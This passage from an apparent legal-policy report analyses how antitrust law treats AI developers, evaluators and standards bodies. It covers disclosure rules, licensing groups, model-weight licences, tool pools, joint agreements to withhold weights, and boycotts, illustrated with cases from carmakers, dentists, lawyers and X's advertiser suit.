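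The department had no intention of challenging VITA. It expected the declarations to increase competition, since patent owners would have a reason to offer attractive terms while the working group could still choose an alternative. It said it might still act if members used the process to rig their declarations or fix the prices of their products.

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), whose standards include the one behind Wi-Fi, chose a milder version that let patent owners state their maximum terms but did not require them to. The department cleared this policy in April 2007. In a report the same month, the department and the Federal Trade Commission said they would usually apply the rule of reason even to joint negotiation of licence terms before a standard is set. They accepted that such negotiation could prevent hold-up, but said they would still challenge a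 sham negotiation used to cover up price-fixing.

In September 2014 IEEE asked the Justice Department to review a much more detailed policy. It defined a "reasonable" royalty as one that excludes any value the patent gains from being in the standard, and it limited when patent owners could seek court orders to stop sales. In February 2015 the department replied that it again had no intention to challenge the policy. In 2020, under new leadership, the department sent IEEE a supplementary letter. It warned that the 2015 policy might discourage innovation and said people had misread the earlier letter as an endorsement. After another change of administration, the department removed the 2020 letter from its list of business reviews and reclassified it. IEEE revised the policy, effective in 2023.

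VITA's simple disclosure rule has therefore held up better than IEEE's attempt to define a fair price, and an AI standards body could adopt a similar one. Before choosing a required test set, the body could ask the owner of each candidate set to declare the worst terms it would impose on users. It could also ask developers to declare the least access they would grant. Each developer would have to answer separately, without discussing its answer with the others, and should remain free to grant more access than it declared.

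### Licensing negotiation groups

In Europe, some companies have begun to negotiate patent licences together through licensing negotiation groups. These groups are the buyers' counterpart of licence pools, in which patent owners offer their rights as a package. Carmakers wanted such a group because connected cars use mobile communication standards, and complying with those standards requires using patents owned by many companies.

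BMW, Mercedes-Benz, Volkswagen and the industrial company Thyssenkrupp proposed the Automotive Licensing Negotiation Group, and in June 2024 the German competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, decided not to object. The group would deal only with standards that other industries also use, so carmakers would make up a small part of the demand for licences. Patent owners could refuse to deal with the group and negotiate with each company separately. Members could also negotiate alone, and they had to limit the information they exchanged.

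The European Commission reached a similar view in an informal guidance letter of July 2025. It considered the same safeguards: a group open to others in the industry, voluntary participation on both sides and restricted information exchange. It used the 15 per cent limit on joint purchasing as its benchmark for the group's share of demand for the licensed technology. The carmakers sell far more than 15 per cent of Europe's cars, but patent royalties are a very small part of the cost of a car, so sharing that cost gives them little help in coordinating car prices. The letter gives guidance on the facts the companies presented and does not bind courts.

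The Commission was also revising its guidelines on technology transfer, which cover licences for patents, software and know-how, because the old rules expired at the end of April 2026. It included a section on negotiation groups in its September 2025 draft. The Commission recognised that these groups can save transaction costs, and distinguished groups that negotiate openly from buyers' cartels. Owners of telecommunications patents had opposed such groups from the start, so anyone designing one should rely on the final 2026 guidelines, not the draft.

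Three AI evaluators could present themselves as a negotiation group for access. They could easily copy the procedural safeguards by making participation voluntary and using separate staff to handle each developer's confidential information. The market share limit would be much harder to meet. Carmakers are a small group among the many companies that need mobile technology, but evaluators are almost the only organisations that want deep access to unreleased models. The three firms account for 60 per cent of paid outside evaluation, four times the Commission's limit, and would fall below that limit only if the relevant market also included developers' internal testing.

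### Access that has no price

Patent royalties are a poor guide to some disputes over access, but the argument that joint bargaining reduces transaction costs does apply. A patent owner can save time by signing one licence with four carmakers, and a developer could save time by agreeing security rules once with four evaluators. In their work on access levels, Charnock and colleagues also expect common standards to shorten negotiations. But a template saves most of that time without joint bargaining.

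The argument about hold-up applies much less to evaluators' access. VITA's members could compare rival technologies before they committed to one, but an evaluator that wants to test GPT-5.6 Sol cannot get access to it from Anthropic instead. OpenAI controls access to the model both before and after anyone writes a standard. Early declarations would help customers and evaluators compare developers, but they would not create competition to supply access to the same model. They would be more useful for test sets, where several owners could compete for a place in the standard.

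A group of evaluators also has less bargaining power than a group of carmakers negotiating a patent royalty, unless a law or an important customer requires an outside evaluation before release. A carmaker can usually keep selling cars while it argues about the royalty, and the patent owner then has to sue, so patent owners fear that a group of buyers will simply delay. An evaluator cannot start work until the developer opens its systems, and it has no comparable way to carry on if developers jointly refuse to grant more access.

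Market shares are also harder to calculate, because revenue doesn't include unpaid work. Suppose evaluators complete 100 paid and 100 unpaid engagements a year, and the three firms carry out 60 of the paid and 20 of the unpaid. Their share is 60 per cent of paid engagements but 40 per cent of all engagements. Counting days of work could give another figure, since an embedded assessment may last months and a simple test only a week. Both shares are well above the safe harbour's 15 per cent limit, but in a closer case the choice of measure could decide whether the firms qualify.

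Courts are less likely to apply the per se rule to an agreement purely about access because no price is involved, but they can also treat lower quality or reduced supply as harm. If developers agree that no evaluator may see a model's activations, access stays free but the evaluations get worse. A developer that would have granted deeper access to win customers' trust can no longer do so.

Common security rules are easier to defend. Developers might agree that anyone with white-box access must work on a computer the developer manages and must not take copies away. Each developer could still decide whether to grant white-box access, and a nervous one might grant it for the first time because the rules made it safer. If developers instead agreed to deny white-box access to all evaluators, they would no longer make that choice individually, and they would have to show why managed computers were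 not secure enough.

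## Setting licence terms for model weights and safety tools

An evaluator with white-box access can study a model on computers the developer controls. A company that wants to build a product on the model, or to run someone else's monitoring tool, needs a copy and a licence to use it. Competition law has detailed rules on such licences, but authorities developed most of them for patents and software. Those rules fit model weights poorly because it is unclear what property rights a developer has in them.

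### What a developer owns

Developers own the copyright in the code their engineers write to train and run a model. Their claim to copyright in the weights is weaker, because a training program sets these billions of numbers automatically. American copyright requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a case about a picture made by an AI system. EU copyright requires a work to be its author's own intellectual creation. A developer could argue that its engineers express themselves through their choice of data and design, but it is not obvious that choosing how a process runs amounts to writing its output.

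The EU also gives a special right to people who invest heavily in collecting, checking or presenting the contents of a database. In *British Horseracing Board v. William Hill* (2004), the Court of Justice held that investment in creating data does not count towards this right. Training creates the weights, so the right probably gives developers little protection.

In both systems, trade secret law protects weights while the developer takes reasonable steps to keep them secret, but that protection ends when the weights are published. A contract can still bind anyone who accepted it. If a user passes the file to someone who has not accepted it, the developer may have no claim against that person unless copyright applies.

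This uncertainty affects the competition analysis. Nobody may use a patented invention without permission, so even a restrictive patent licence usually lets someone do more than before. If no exclusive right covers a set of published weights, a "licence" that forbids some uses may simply remove freedom the user already had. Developers who jointly adopt such a restriction could not easily argue that it opened up a technology.

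Intellectual property rights in safety tools are more conventional than those in model weights. Copyright covers the code of a monitoring program, and a patent might cover its method. A test set may qualify for copyright or the database right, and its owner can keep the questions secret.

### Whether weights are "technology rights"

The EU exempts many licences in advance through a block exemption, a regulation that applies Article 101(3) to a whole category of agreements. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2026/877* (2026) took effect on 1 May 2026, the day after the 2014 regulation on technology licences expired, and runs until 30 April 2038. It covers licences of "technology rights", which it limits to know-how, patents, utility models, design rights, semiconductor layouts, certain extensions of patents on medicines and similar products, plant breeders' certificates and software copyrights. Model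 weights are not on the list, so the regulation covers licences of them only if they qualify as know-how or software.

Know-how means a package of practical information that results from experience and testing and is secret, substantial and identified. Unpublished weights are secret because they are not easily accessible, substantial because a licensee needs them to make its product, and identified if the parties specify the file in their contract. A confidential licence of such weights would probably qualify, although an opponent could object that nobody can read any practical information in the numbers.

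Published weights cannot be know-how because anyone can download them. If secret weights become public, the know-how exemption for a licence ends, unless the licensee leaked them, in which case the licence stays exempt for its full term.

The software route works for the code that comes with a model, but it works for the weights only if a court treats them as a computer program, and they look more like data that a program reads. Even then, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 101 of the Treaty* (2026) exclude software that users download after clicking "I agree", which is how many people get open-weight models. The guidelines do cover a licensee that builds software into its own product or adds significant value by modifying it, so they would cover a company that fine-tunes a licensed model and sells the result as a medical assistant.

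| What the owner licenses | Likely protection | Likely position under the regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Secret weights, for building a product | Trade secrecy and contract | Covered as know-how |
| Published weights, with a click-through licence | Contract, perhaps copyright | Not covered |
| Monitoring code, for use inside a product | Software copyright, perhaps a patent | Covered |
| A private test set, for producing evaluations | Secrecy, perhaps copyright or the database right | Covered if it is know-how; otherwise similar principles may apply |
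| Weights or tools, for research only | Any of these | Not covered; the rules on research agreements are closer |

The Commission generally applies the same principles to a protected database that a licensee uses to produce goods or services. For unprotected data, it decides case by case whether those principles are suitable, and published weights could fall into that category. A licence outside the regulation is not presumed illegal, but the parties have to assess it individually.

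To be exempt, a licence of the right kind must also have only two parties, though the Commission applies similar principles to comparable licences with more. Competitors may together hold no more than 20 per cent of any relevant market, while companies that do not compete may each hold up to 30 per cent. Competitors lose the exemption for the whole agreement if they restrict a licensee's use of its own technology or, with some exceptions, if they fix prices, divide customers or limit output.

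The same goes for a restriction on either party's research, unless the restriction is indispensable to keep know-how secret. Meta's original Llama 3 licence, for example, prohibited licensees from using the model or its outputs to improve other large language models, a rule Meta relaxed in Llama 3.1. Competing developers that put such a clause in a private licence could lose the exemption.

### A shared licence text

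A standards body can avoid much of this difficulty by publishing a licence text and letting each developer decide whether to use it. The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source projects, did this in 2025 with OpenMDW, short for Open Model, Data and Weights. The text grants permission under whatever copyright, patent, database or trade secret rights the developer has, so nobody needs to settle which of them covers the weights. Users may modify and share the model for free if they pass on the licence and existing notices. They lose these permissions if they sue claiming that the model infringes a patent or copyright.

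Developers that use OpenMDW all charge the same price, zero. Similar pricing led to an antitrust claim over the GNU General Public License, which covers Linux. Daniel Wallace, who wanted to sell a competing operating system, alleged that IBM, Red Hat and others had conspired to fix the price of Linux at zero. The Seventh Circuit rejected the claim in *Wallace v. IBM* (2006). It reasoned that the companies had no prospect of driving out rivals and then raising the price, because the licence guaranteed that anyone could keep copying the software for free. That reasoning applies well to OpenMDW, but it would protect developers less if they promised each other never to offer a different licence.

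Some developers want to forbid dangerous uses, so a standards body could offer optional clauses alongside a permissive text. BigScience, an international research project, released its BLOOM model in 2022 under a licence that banned a list of harmful uses and required users to pass the bans on. A shared clause against building weapons would hardly affect competition between developers, but one against training rival models would affect it a great deal. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each had terms that restrict the use of their services to develop competing models. If they now agreed to keep those terms, a start-up could no longer hope that one of them would drop the restriction to win its business.

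An openness standard sets conditions for using a label instead of supplying a contract. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, published its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. The definition requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. Meta's licence does not meet it because of the licence's use policy and its special rule for companies with more than 700 million users. Meta can still publish under its own terms, and customers who care about the label can choose another model.

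### Pooling safety tools

In a technology pool, several owners combine their technologies and license them as a package. If five owners each negotiate with 20 developers, they need 100 contracts. A pool would need only 25, five with the owners and 20 with the developers.

The effect on price depends on whether the tools are complements or substitutes. Complements are tools that a user needs together, such as a set of biological test questions and the software that runs the test safely. Substitutes are tools that can replace each other, such as two equally good sets of questions.

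Suppose 140 developers would take a set of two complementary tools if it were free, and one drops out for every $1,000 added to the total price. Each tool costs its owner $10,000 per customer to support. If the tools have different owners who set their prices separately, each owner chooses its price *p* to maximise (*p* − 10)(140 − *p* − *q*), where *q* is the other owner's price and all prices are in thousands of dollars. The best choice is *p* = (150 − *q*)/2. Both owners face the same problem, so each charges $50,000 and a developer pays $100,000 for the set.

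A pool instead maximises (*P* − 20)(140 − *P*), where *P* is the package price in thousands of dollars, and charges $80,000. When one owner raises its price, it also reduces the other owner's sales. The total price falls because a pool takes that loss into account, while owners who set prices separately ignore it.

When the tools are substitutes, buyers need only one, and two equally good sellers undercut each other until the price is close to the $10,000 cost. A pool removes that rivalry and charges $75,000, the price that maximises (*P* − 10)(140 − *P*), where *P* is in thousands of dollars.

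| Tools and licensing | Price the buyer pays | Buyers | Profit per owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complements, separately | $100,000 | 40 | $1.6 million |
| Complements, in a pool | $80,000 | 60 | $1.8 million |
| Substitutes, separately | About $10,000 | About 130 | Close to zero |
| Substitutes, in a pool | $75,000 | 65 | $2.1 million |

These royalties are invented, and real tools rarely belong to only one group. Two biological test sets may overlap but catch different failures. The Commission treats partly substitutable technologies as complements if users would probably want both because they work better together. A pool could collect evidence of this by asking developers which tools they bought before the pool existed.

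Economists disagree about whether a right to license independently would solve the problem. Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole showed in 2004 how such a right can separate good pools from bad ones. In the example, either owner of a substitute could offer its tool outside the pool for $60,000, attract 80 buyers and bring in $4 million instead of $2.1 million. Owners of complements could not undercut their pool, because their separate prices add up to more than the package price.

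The Commission doubts that owners of substitutes would use this right, because doing so would reduce their joint profit. In the example, if one owner licensed separately, the other would soon respond, and both would go back to earning almost nothing. Two owners who expect to share a market for years may well prefer $2.1 million every year to $4 million once. The Commission therefore considers that a pool with significant substitutes is likely to restrict competition and unlikely to qualify for an exemption, even if its members are free to license separately.

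#### The EU conditions

The 2026 regulation excludes pools, as it does licensing negotiation groups, but the guidelines contain a safe harbour that applies however large the pool's market share is. It has eight conditions:

1. All interested owners can take part in creating the pool.
2. The pool tells users which rights it includes.
3. It takes only essential technologies and explains how it identifies them.
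4. The members exchange sensitive information only as far as the pool requires.
5. Owners license their technology to the pool non-exclusively.
6. The pool licenses all potential users on FRAND terms and does not charge twice for the same rights.
7. Owners and users may challenge the validity and essentiality of the rights.
8. They may also develop competing products and technology.

A technology is essential if users have no viable substitute for it, either to make the product or to comply with the standard. A standards body can therefore make a test set essential by requiring it by name. It would do better to describe what a test set must measure and let developers choose any set that qualifies. Rival test sets would then remain substitutes, so their owners should not put them in the same licensing pool.

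An AI test set can also quickly stop being essential, because its questions may leak or a better set may appear within months. The Commission suggests that pools offer a licence without the outdated part at a correspondingly lower price. It also gives less weight to experts who depend on the pool or its members. This could be difficult in practice because many people who can judge a biological test set work for evaluators that own one.

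FRAND terms need some adaptation too. A per-user royalty works for a developer that sells access through its own interface, because it can count its users, but a developer that publishes weights cannot count the copies. Charging it a per-user royalty on a safeguard inside the model might keep it from publishing. A flat fee per release would avoid this, though it would burden small developers more. The Commission accepts different royalties for different product markets, but a dominant pool should not discriminate within one market or favour licensees because they also contribute technology. Three developers that founded such a pool could not charge themselves less than their rivals just for being founders.

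#### The Avanci letter

In a July 2020 business review letter, the US Justice Department said it had no present intention to challenge Avanci's plan for a large patent pool. The pool would license patents that carmakers need to connect vehicles to 5G mobile networks. The department thought this could save carmakers many separate negotiations, and it relied on several safeguards. Avanci would limit the pool to essential patents and use independent experts to check that they were essential, and patent owners would remain free to license separately.

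Avanci planned to license carmakers but not their parts suppliers. Continental, a supplier that wanted its own licence, had already sued over Avanci's licensing for earlier mobile standards. A Texas court dismissed the suit in 2020, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2022.

The European safe harbour is stricter on this point because it requires a pool to license its technology to all potential licensees. A pool that licensed safety tools only to developers might get a favourable letter from American antitrust authorities, yet fall outside the safe harbour if evaluators also needed the tools to sell their services. The body could avoid this risk by licensing both groups from the start.

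### Agreements to hold back weights

A developer may lawfully decide on its own not to publish model weights because they might help someone build a weapon. If competing developers agree not to publish, they may be limiting output, which American courts often condemn per se when the agreement is not part of any wider cooperation. Article 101 specifically mentions agreements that limit production or technical development.

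An agreement to stop publishing model weights can hurt customers even if they can still use the models through a paid interface, which the developers could cite as evidence that they have not cut output. Suppose three developers sell access to closed models for $10 per million tokens, and two of them also publish smaller models that independent hosts run for $2. If those two stop publishing new weights, the $2 models will gradually become outdated, and all three developers may sell more at $10. Researchers and companies that modify published models would lose more, since an interface seldom lets them change the weights directly. A developer that never meant to publish gives up little by joining the agreement, but its promise not to publish may persuade the others to stop.

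Two cases about car exhausts show how authorities treat agreements that hold a technology back. Both involved joint engineering work with a respectable purpose.

#### American carmakers and smog

By the early 1950s, scientists had traced much of the smog in Los Angeles to cars. On 1 July 1955 the American carmakers signed an agreement to license their pollution-control patents to one another and exchange technical data through their trade association. Federal judge Manuel Real (1973) later wrote in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* that the carmakers had also agreed that none of them would publish its development data or offer a finished device to the public unless all the others agreed.

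In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the Automobile Manufacturers Association, General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors. The department charged them with conspiring to eliminate competition in developing and installing pollution controls and in buying other people's patents, according to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970). Time reported that the department alleged the carmakers introduced some controls only because outside firms had developed similar ones. The department also accused them of using the joint licence to hold down what they paid outsiders for patents. The companies denied wrongdoing, and Chrysler said the charges would inhibit joint work on pollution.

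A grand jury had already investigated for 18 months without returning an indictment. After eight months of negotiation, the parties settled through a consent decree, a court order that both sides agree to. Several states and local governments tried to intervene, mainly to block the settlement and force a trial, because a judgment against the carmakers would have helped their own claims for treble damages. Failing that, they wanted the decree to admit liability. The judge refused and entered the decree on 29 October 1969.

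ELR's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of the United States* (1981) reports that the original decree barred the carmakers from sharing confidential information about their emission technology and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators. The government later agreed to relax the decree. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) still banned agreements to delay installing devices, but it allowed otherwise lawful joint research. The carmakers could also file joint statements with regulators, as long as they did not agree to withhold their individual ones. If they agreed to restrict publicity about research or to value an outsider's patents together, they generally had to send the Justice Department a copy of the agreement. They also had to license the older patents from the 1955 arrangement to anyone who asked,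 without charging royalties of their own. The modified judgment expired after five years.

The government never proved its case at trial, so the decree is weak evidence of what a court would have found illegal. The later private cases did not settle that question either. States and cities asked Judge Real to make the carmakers fit pollution controls, at their own expense, to cars already on the road. He refused because antitrust remedies exist to restore competition, and the plaintiffs were really asking him to stop a nuisance. They had also conceded that they were not trying to prove any specific delay. He noted that the cross-licence was not illegal in itself.

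AI developers could therefore share research on making published weights harder to misuse, and license the resulting patents to one another. The dangerous part of the 1955 arrangement was each company's veto over what the others could publish or sell. A committee of developers that had to approve every release of weights would have the same power.

#### German carmakers and clean diesel

The European Commission issued a formal decision in a similar case in July 2021. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, including Audi and Porsche, had held regular technical meetings about diesel cars. They were developing a system that removes nitrogen oxides by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue into the exhaust. A car that uses more AdBlue can clean its exhaust better but needs a larger tank or more frequent refills.

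Between June 2009 and October 2014, the companies agreed on AdBlue tank sizes and on how far a car should travel between refills, and reached a common understanding of average AdBlue consumption. Each therefore knew that the others would not compete by cleaning exhaust much better than the law required. The Commission's press release, in EACCNY's *Antitrust*, describes this as a restriction by object in the form of a limitation of technical development. It was the first time the Commission had prohibited a cartel solely on that ground, with no price fixing or division of markets.

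The fines totalled €875,189,000, with Volkswagen owing about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler escaped a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel. All three admitted their involvement and received a 10 per cent settlement discount, and the Commission took off another 20 per cent because the case was novel. It dropped a related allegation about petrol particle filters for lack of evidence. It did not decide whether the cars met emission standards, and it found no sign that the companies had coordinated on the software some carmakers used to cheat in official tests.

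The Commission's competition department also wrote to the companies about the rest of their cooperation. Its letter, *Case AT.40178* (European Commission, 2021), lists eight activities that the department saw no reason to investigate further. Six of them have fairly close parallels in AI.

| What the carmakers did together | Reason for not pursuing it | Possible AI parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Developed a software platform for dosing AdBlue | Each company configured it for its own cars | A shared monitoring program that each developer adjusts |
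| Standardised the filler neck | Drivers could use any bottle or pump, with no apparent effect on cleaning | A common file format for test results |
| Wrote minimum quality requirements for parts | Each company could demand more | A minimum security test for published weights |
| Focused joint development on liquid systems | Each could develop other technologies | Joint research on one way to resist tampering |
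| Discussed a refill network | They shared demand data only in anonymous, combined form | Combined figures on demand for testing computers |
| Prepared a common position on future laws | They could use it only to influence legislation | Joint comments on a proposed rule for releasing weights |

The other two were quality standards for AdBlue and warnings that the tank was running low. The letter is the department's view, not a formal decision, but it is unusually specific about what engineers from competing companies may discuss.

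#### Common conditions for release

The German case is most directly relevant to agreements between AI developers that cap safety, such as a promise not to test published weights more thoroughly than the law requires. An agreement to withhold weights differs in that the developers would say the product they held back was dangerous, whereas the carmakers held back a cleaner one. The developers would still have to justify the restriction on safety grounds, a reason neither group of carmakers could give for its delay.

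A standards body that wants common conditions for releasing model weights has less restrictive options than requiring its approval. A rule such as "No member will publish the weights of a model above capability level X without the committee's approval" gives competitors a veto over a product, which they could use to protect their paid services. The members could instead agree on a test for published weights, such as whether a skilled team can remove the model's safeguards within 100 hours of fine-tuning. Each developer that claimed to meet the standard would run the test, publish the result, and then decide for itself whether to release.

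The threshold also needs careful wording. If level X fell just above the founders' own published models and just below a rival's next one, the rival would have good reason to suspect that it was chosen to exclude them. The body could tie the threshold to a specific danger, such as real help with making a pathogen, and let outside experts set it. It should also let a developer publish a modified version that removes the danger, so that the rule does not keep the whole model off the market.

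## Enforcing terms by refusing to deal or to certify

If a standards body only asks developers to run a test and publish the result, a developer that skips the test loses very little. Members that comply may resent paying for a rule their rivals ignore, and someone will eventually propose a penalty. The founders of the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI have not yet decided what penalties it could impose. A private body can penalise an offender mainly by getting its members, or other companies, to stop doing business with the offender. Competition law can treat an agreement to do so as unlawful even where the standard behind it is lawful.

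### Five kinds of pressure

| Means | Who agrees with whom | What the target loses |
|---|---|---|
| Publish who complies | Members agree on the criteria; readers act separately | Reputation, and customers who care about the result |
| Withhold a certificate | Members agree on who qualifies | The label, and any business that depends on it |
| Expel a member | The remaining members agree with one another | Its vote, shared research and other benefits |
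| Jointly refuse to evaluate | Competing evaluators agree with one another | Outside testing, and perhaps a release date |
| Ask customers or cloud providers to stay away | Members agree to ask, and those who consent join the agreement | Sales, or the computing it needs to operate |

Publishing accurate findings carries the least antitrust risk. In *Schachar v. American Academy of Ophthalmology* (1989), surgeons who performed a new operation for short-sightedness sued an association of eye doctors for calling it "experimental". The Seventh Circuit found no restraint of trade because the association had not stopped anyone from operating or punished anyone who did. An AI standards body could rely on the same reasoning if it accurately reported that a developer had given evaluators five days and no access to the model's chain of thought.

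A certificate is similar as long as people can ignore it. When the American Petroleum Institute was slow to approve an unusual rod for oil pumps, the manufacturer sued. The Fifth Circuit rejected the claim in 1988 because oil companies could still buy rods without the institute's mark. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), however, a gas industry association refused its seal to a new burner, and its member gas companies allegedly would not supply gas for burners without the seal, so customers who bought the burner could not use it. The Supreme Court held that the manufacturer had alleged a per se violation.

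Cloud providers could do the same to an AI developer. If a standards body withholds a certificate and the large cloud providers agree not to host uncertified models, the developer may have nowhere to run its product. Some of those providers also sell their own models, so they would be cutting off a competitor.

### When the per se rule applies

American courts used to condemn group boycotts fairly readily. The Supreme Court narrowed the rule against them in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985). About 100 office-supply retailers in the Pacific Northwest belonged to a purchasing cooperative that charged members and outsiders the same prices but shared its profits among members. In 1978 the members expelled Pacific, which ran a wholesale business alongside its shop, and gave it no notice, hearing or explanation.

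An appeals court thought the lack of a hearing made the expulsion illegal per se. The Supreme Court disagreed, saying that the per se rule generally covers joint efforts to harm a competitor by cutting it off from supplies, customers or facilities it needs. The firms in these boycotts often dominate their market and have no plausible argument that the refusal makes business more efficient. A purchasing cooperative, by contrast, needs membership rules to work well. Unless the cooperative has market power or exclusive access to something essential, a court should assess an expulsion under the rule of reason.

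Expulsion from a discussion group such as the Frontier Model Forum would therefore rarely be illegal per se, since a developer can sell models without belonging to it. Losing access to a scarce model or test could be more serious. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* describes Project Glasswing, a consortium whose members got exclusive access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview to look for flaws in critical infrastructure. If members voted out a competing security company, that company could argue that it had lost something it couldn't get elsewhere. There would be no agreement among competitors to exclude the company if Anthropic alone chose whom to supply.

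Joint testing could raise the same issue. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's publicly released models (Felstead 2026, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*). Two companies may run such an exchange without inviting every developer. But if the largest developers made it permanent and customers came to expect the results, excluding a smaller rival would do more damage.

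### The dentists who withheld X-rays

*FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986) is the case closest to a joint denial of access. Dental insurers wanted to pay only for necessary treatment, so they asked dentists to send X-rays with their claims. Some dentists formed a federation whose members agreed to refuse. It had fewer than 100 members, but they included nearly all the dental specialists in Anderson and about two thirds of those around Lafayette.

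The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the Federal Trade Commission's order against the federation. The Court did not apply the per se rule, because the dentists' refusal was not meant to keep insurers from dealing with a competing dentist. It still found the agreement unlawful without a detailed study of the market, because the FTC had shown that insurers in those two areas could not get the X-rays they wanted.

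The dentists argued that X-rays alone give an incomplete picture and that insurers might deny patients treatment they needed. The Court found no evidence that insurers had done so. It also objected to the argument itself, because the dentists were jointly deciding what information their customers could be trusted with.

Suppose several large customers ask developers for outside evaluations that include the raw chain of thought, and the developers agree not to provide it. If they say that outsiders would misread the chain of thought, they are repeating the dentists' argument. A stronger argument would be that it reveals how to copy a model, since the X-rays did not contain the dentists' trade secrets. But each developer could protect its own secrets without an agreement, so they would still have to explain why they needed one.

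The analogy is weaker when evaluators ask for access on their own behalf. The insurers were paying for treatment, while an evaluator usually either supplies a service or works unpaid with the developer's permission. The evaluator would need to show how the refusal harmed competition, for example by making evaluations worse or by removing a reason for developers to compete on openness.

### Strikes and protests

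Evaluators who jointly refuse to work must take account of *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990). Washington, D.C., paid private lawyers $30 an hour in court and $20 an hour outside it to defend poor people accused of crimes. In September 1983, about 90 of the roughly 100 lawyers who regularly took these cases stopped accepting new ones until the city raised the fees. The courts soon faced a crisis, and within about two weeks the city agreed to an increase.

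The Supreme Court treated the lawyers' boycott as price fixing and applied the per se rule, even though many city officials sympathised with the lawyers and better pay might have given defendants better representation. It didn't matter that the customer was a government or that the lawyers wanted new legislation, because they had used a restraint of trade to get that legislation.

If the three evaluators in the running example stopped work until their daily rate rose from $10,000 to $12,000, the same rule would almost certainly apply. If they demanded only the right to publish their findings, a court would probably use the rule of reason. They would be safer if they left out any demand that would increase the number of paid days.

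The lawyers had invoked *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982). In 1966, Black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, began boycotting white merchants to demand racial equality. The merchants sued and won more than $1.2 million in the state courts. The Supreme Court overturned the award, holding that the First Amendment protects the peaceful parts of a political boycott. In the lawyers' case, the Court said the Mississippi boycotters had sought equal rights and no special advantage, whereas the lawyers wanted higher pay.

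A protest by AI users who cancel their subscriptions is therefore easy to defend, and a campaign by an advocacy group that sells nothing to developers probably is too. In 1980 an appeals court protected the National Organization for Women when it urged groups not to hold conventions in states that had not ratified the Equal Rights Amendment. Evaluators are harder to classify. A nonprofit that takes no payment, such as Transluce, has a better claim to protection for political activity than a firm that charges by the day, but it still competes for access, staff and donations, and it may gain from the terms it demands.

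### The refusal to license a safer saw

A boycott can also keep a safety technology off the market, as SawStop alleged in *SD3 v. Black & Decker*. SawStop had developed a device that stops a table saw's blade when it touches skin. It offered the device to the large saw manufacturers from about 2000, but none of them took a licence. SawStop claimed that the manufacturers had agreed at a trade association meeting in October 2001 not to license the device, because if one company made safer saws, injured customers could more easily sue the others for not doing so.

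A trial judge dismissed the case, but in 2015 the Fourth Circuit voted two to one to revive the boycott claim against most of the manufacturers. SawStop had given a date, a motive and the names of people who attended the meeting. Ryobi had also come close to signing a licence before the talks collapsed. But royalties and the cost of redesigning its saws gave each manufacturer its own reason to refuse. The court left that dispute for later, and it was never resolved because the trial judge then ruled that SawStop had missed the four-year deadline for suing. The Fourth Circuit upheld that ruling in 2018.

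AI developers could have a similar motive. If one gives evaluators full white-box access or adopts a new monitoring tool, regulators and injured users may ask why the others did not. Each developer may decide on its own that the tool is too expensive, but an agreement that nobody will adopt it first would be much harder to justify than a joint refusal to deal with an unsafe product. Such an agreement would protect developers from competing on safety.

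### The advertisers' boycott of X

In the most prominent recent dispute, advertisers said they were protecting their brands. The World Federation of Advertisers (WFA) set up the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM) in 2019 to develop common rules on harmful online content. Many advertisers left Twitter, now X, after Elon Musk bought it in 2022 and loosened its content rules. In August 2024 X sued the federation and several advertisers, including Mars and CVS, alleging that they had organised a boycott through GARM. X later added other defendants, including Lego. According to Mekelburg, in *Elon Musk's X loses case alleging advertiser boycott of its platform*, the companies replied that each had reacted independently.

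Judge Jane Boyle dismissed the case on 26 March 2026 and did not let X amend its complaint again. A private claimant must show antitrust injury, meaning a loss that results from reduced competition. Boyle found only that "its customers collectively chose X's competitors over X", as quoted by Simpson Thacher (2026), the law firm that represented Tyson Foods.

Techdirt's *Turns Out That Advertisers Not Wanting To Fund Neo-Nazi-Adjacent Content* is scornful of X but quotes much of the ruling. Boyle considered two ways the boycott might have harmed competition. The first was that a competing platform was behind it or that advertisers had agreed to favour one, but X had alleged neither. The second was that GARM was a middleman between X and its customers, but GARM had not bought advertising space from X for resale, so Boyle saw its refusal as the customers themselves deciding not to buy.

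X appealed to the Fifth Circuit, where its lawyers argued that Boyle had "asked the wrong questions and gave the wrong answers" (Koenig (2026), in *X Corp. Asks 5th Circ. To Revive Advertiser Boycott Suit*). The Justice Department supported X on antitrust injury (Koenig (2026), in *DOJ Backs X Corp.'s 5th Circ. Advertiser Boycott Appeal*). An economist's brief also supported X on this point, arguing that joint bargaining by an association's members directly harms the company they are bargaining with (Yun (2026), in *Brief for Amicus Curiae, Professor John Yun in Support of Appellant*).

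The most useful criticism is *AAI Urges Fifth Circuit to Clarify Antitrust Injury Doctrine*, in which the American Antitrust Institute, supporting neither side, argues that Boyle confused whether X suffered the right kind of injury with whether the boycott harmed competition. To decide the first issue, the institute argues, a court should assume that the boycott was illegal and ask whether X's losses came from the part that reduced competition. On that assumption they did, because buyers acting together had kept X from competing for their business. The institute takes no position on whether the boycott actually harmed competition.

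This distinction could decide whether evaluators can sue developers. Suppose the three large developers, without being asked by a competing evaluator, agree never to hire an evaluator that published an embarrassing report. Under Boyle's reasoning, the evaluator might have no antitrust claim against these customers, even though it had lost most of its market. That would be hard to reconcile with *Mandeville Island Farms*, in which the Supreme Court sided with beet farmers who had sued their own customer over its price agreement with other refiners. The evaluator should be able to meet the injury requirement and argue the merits.

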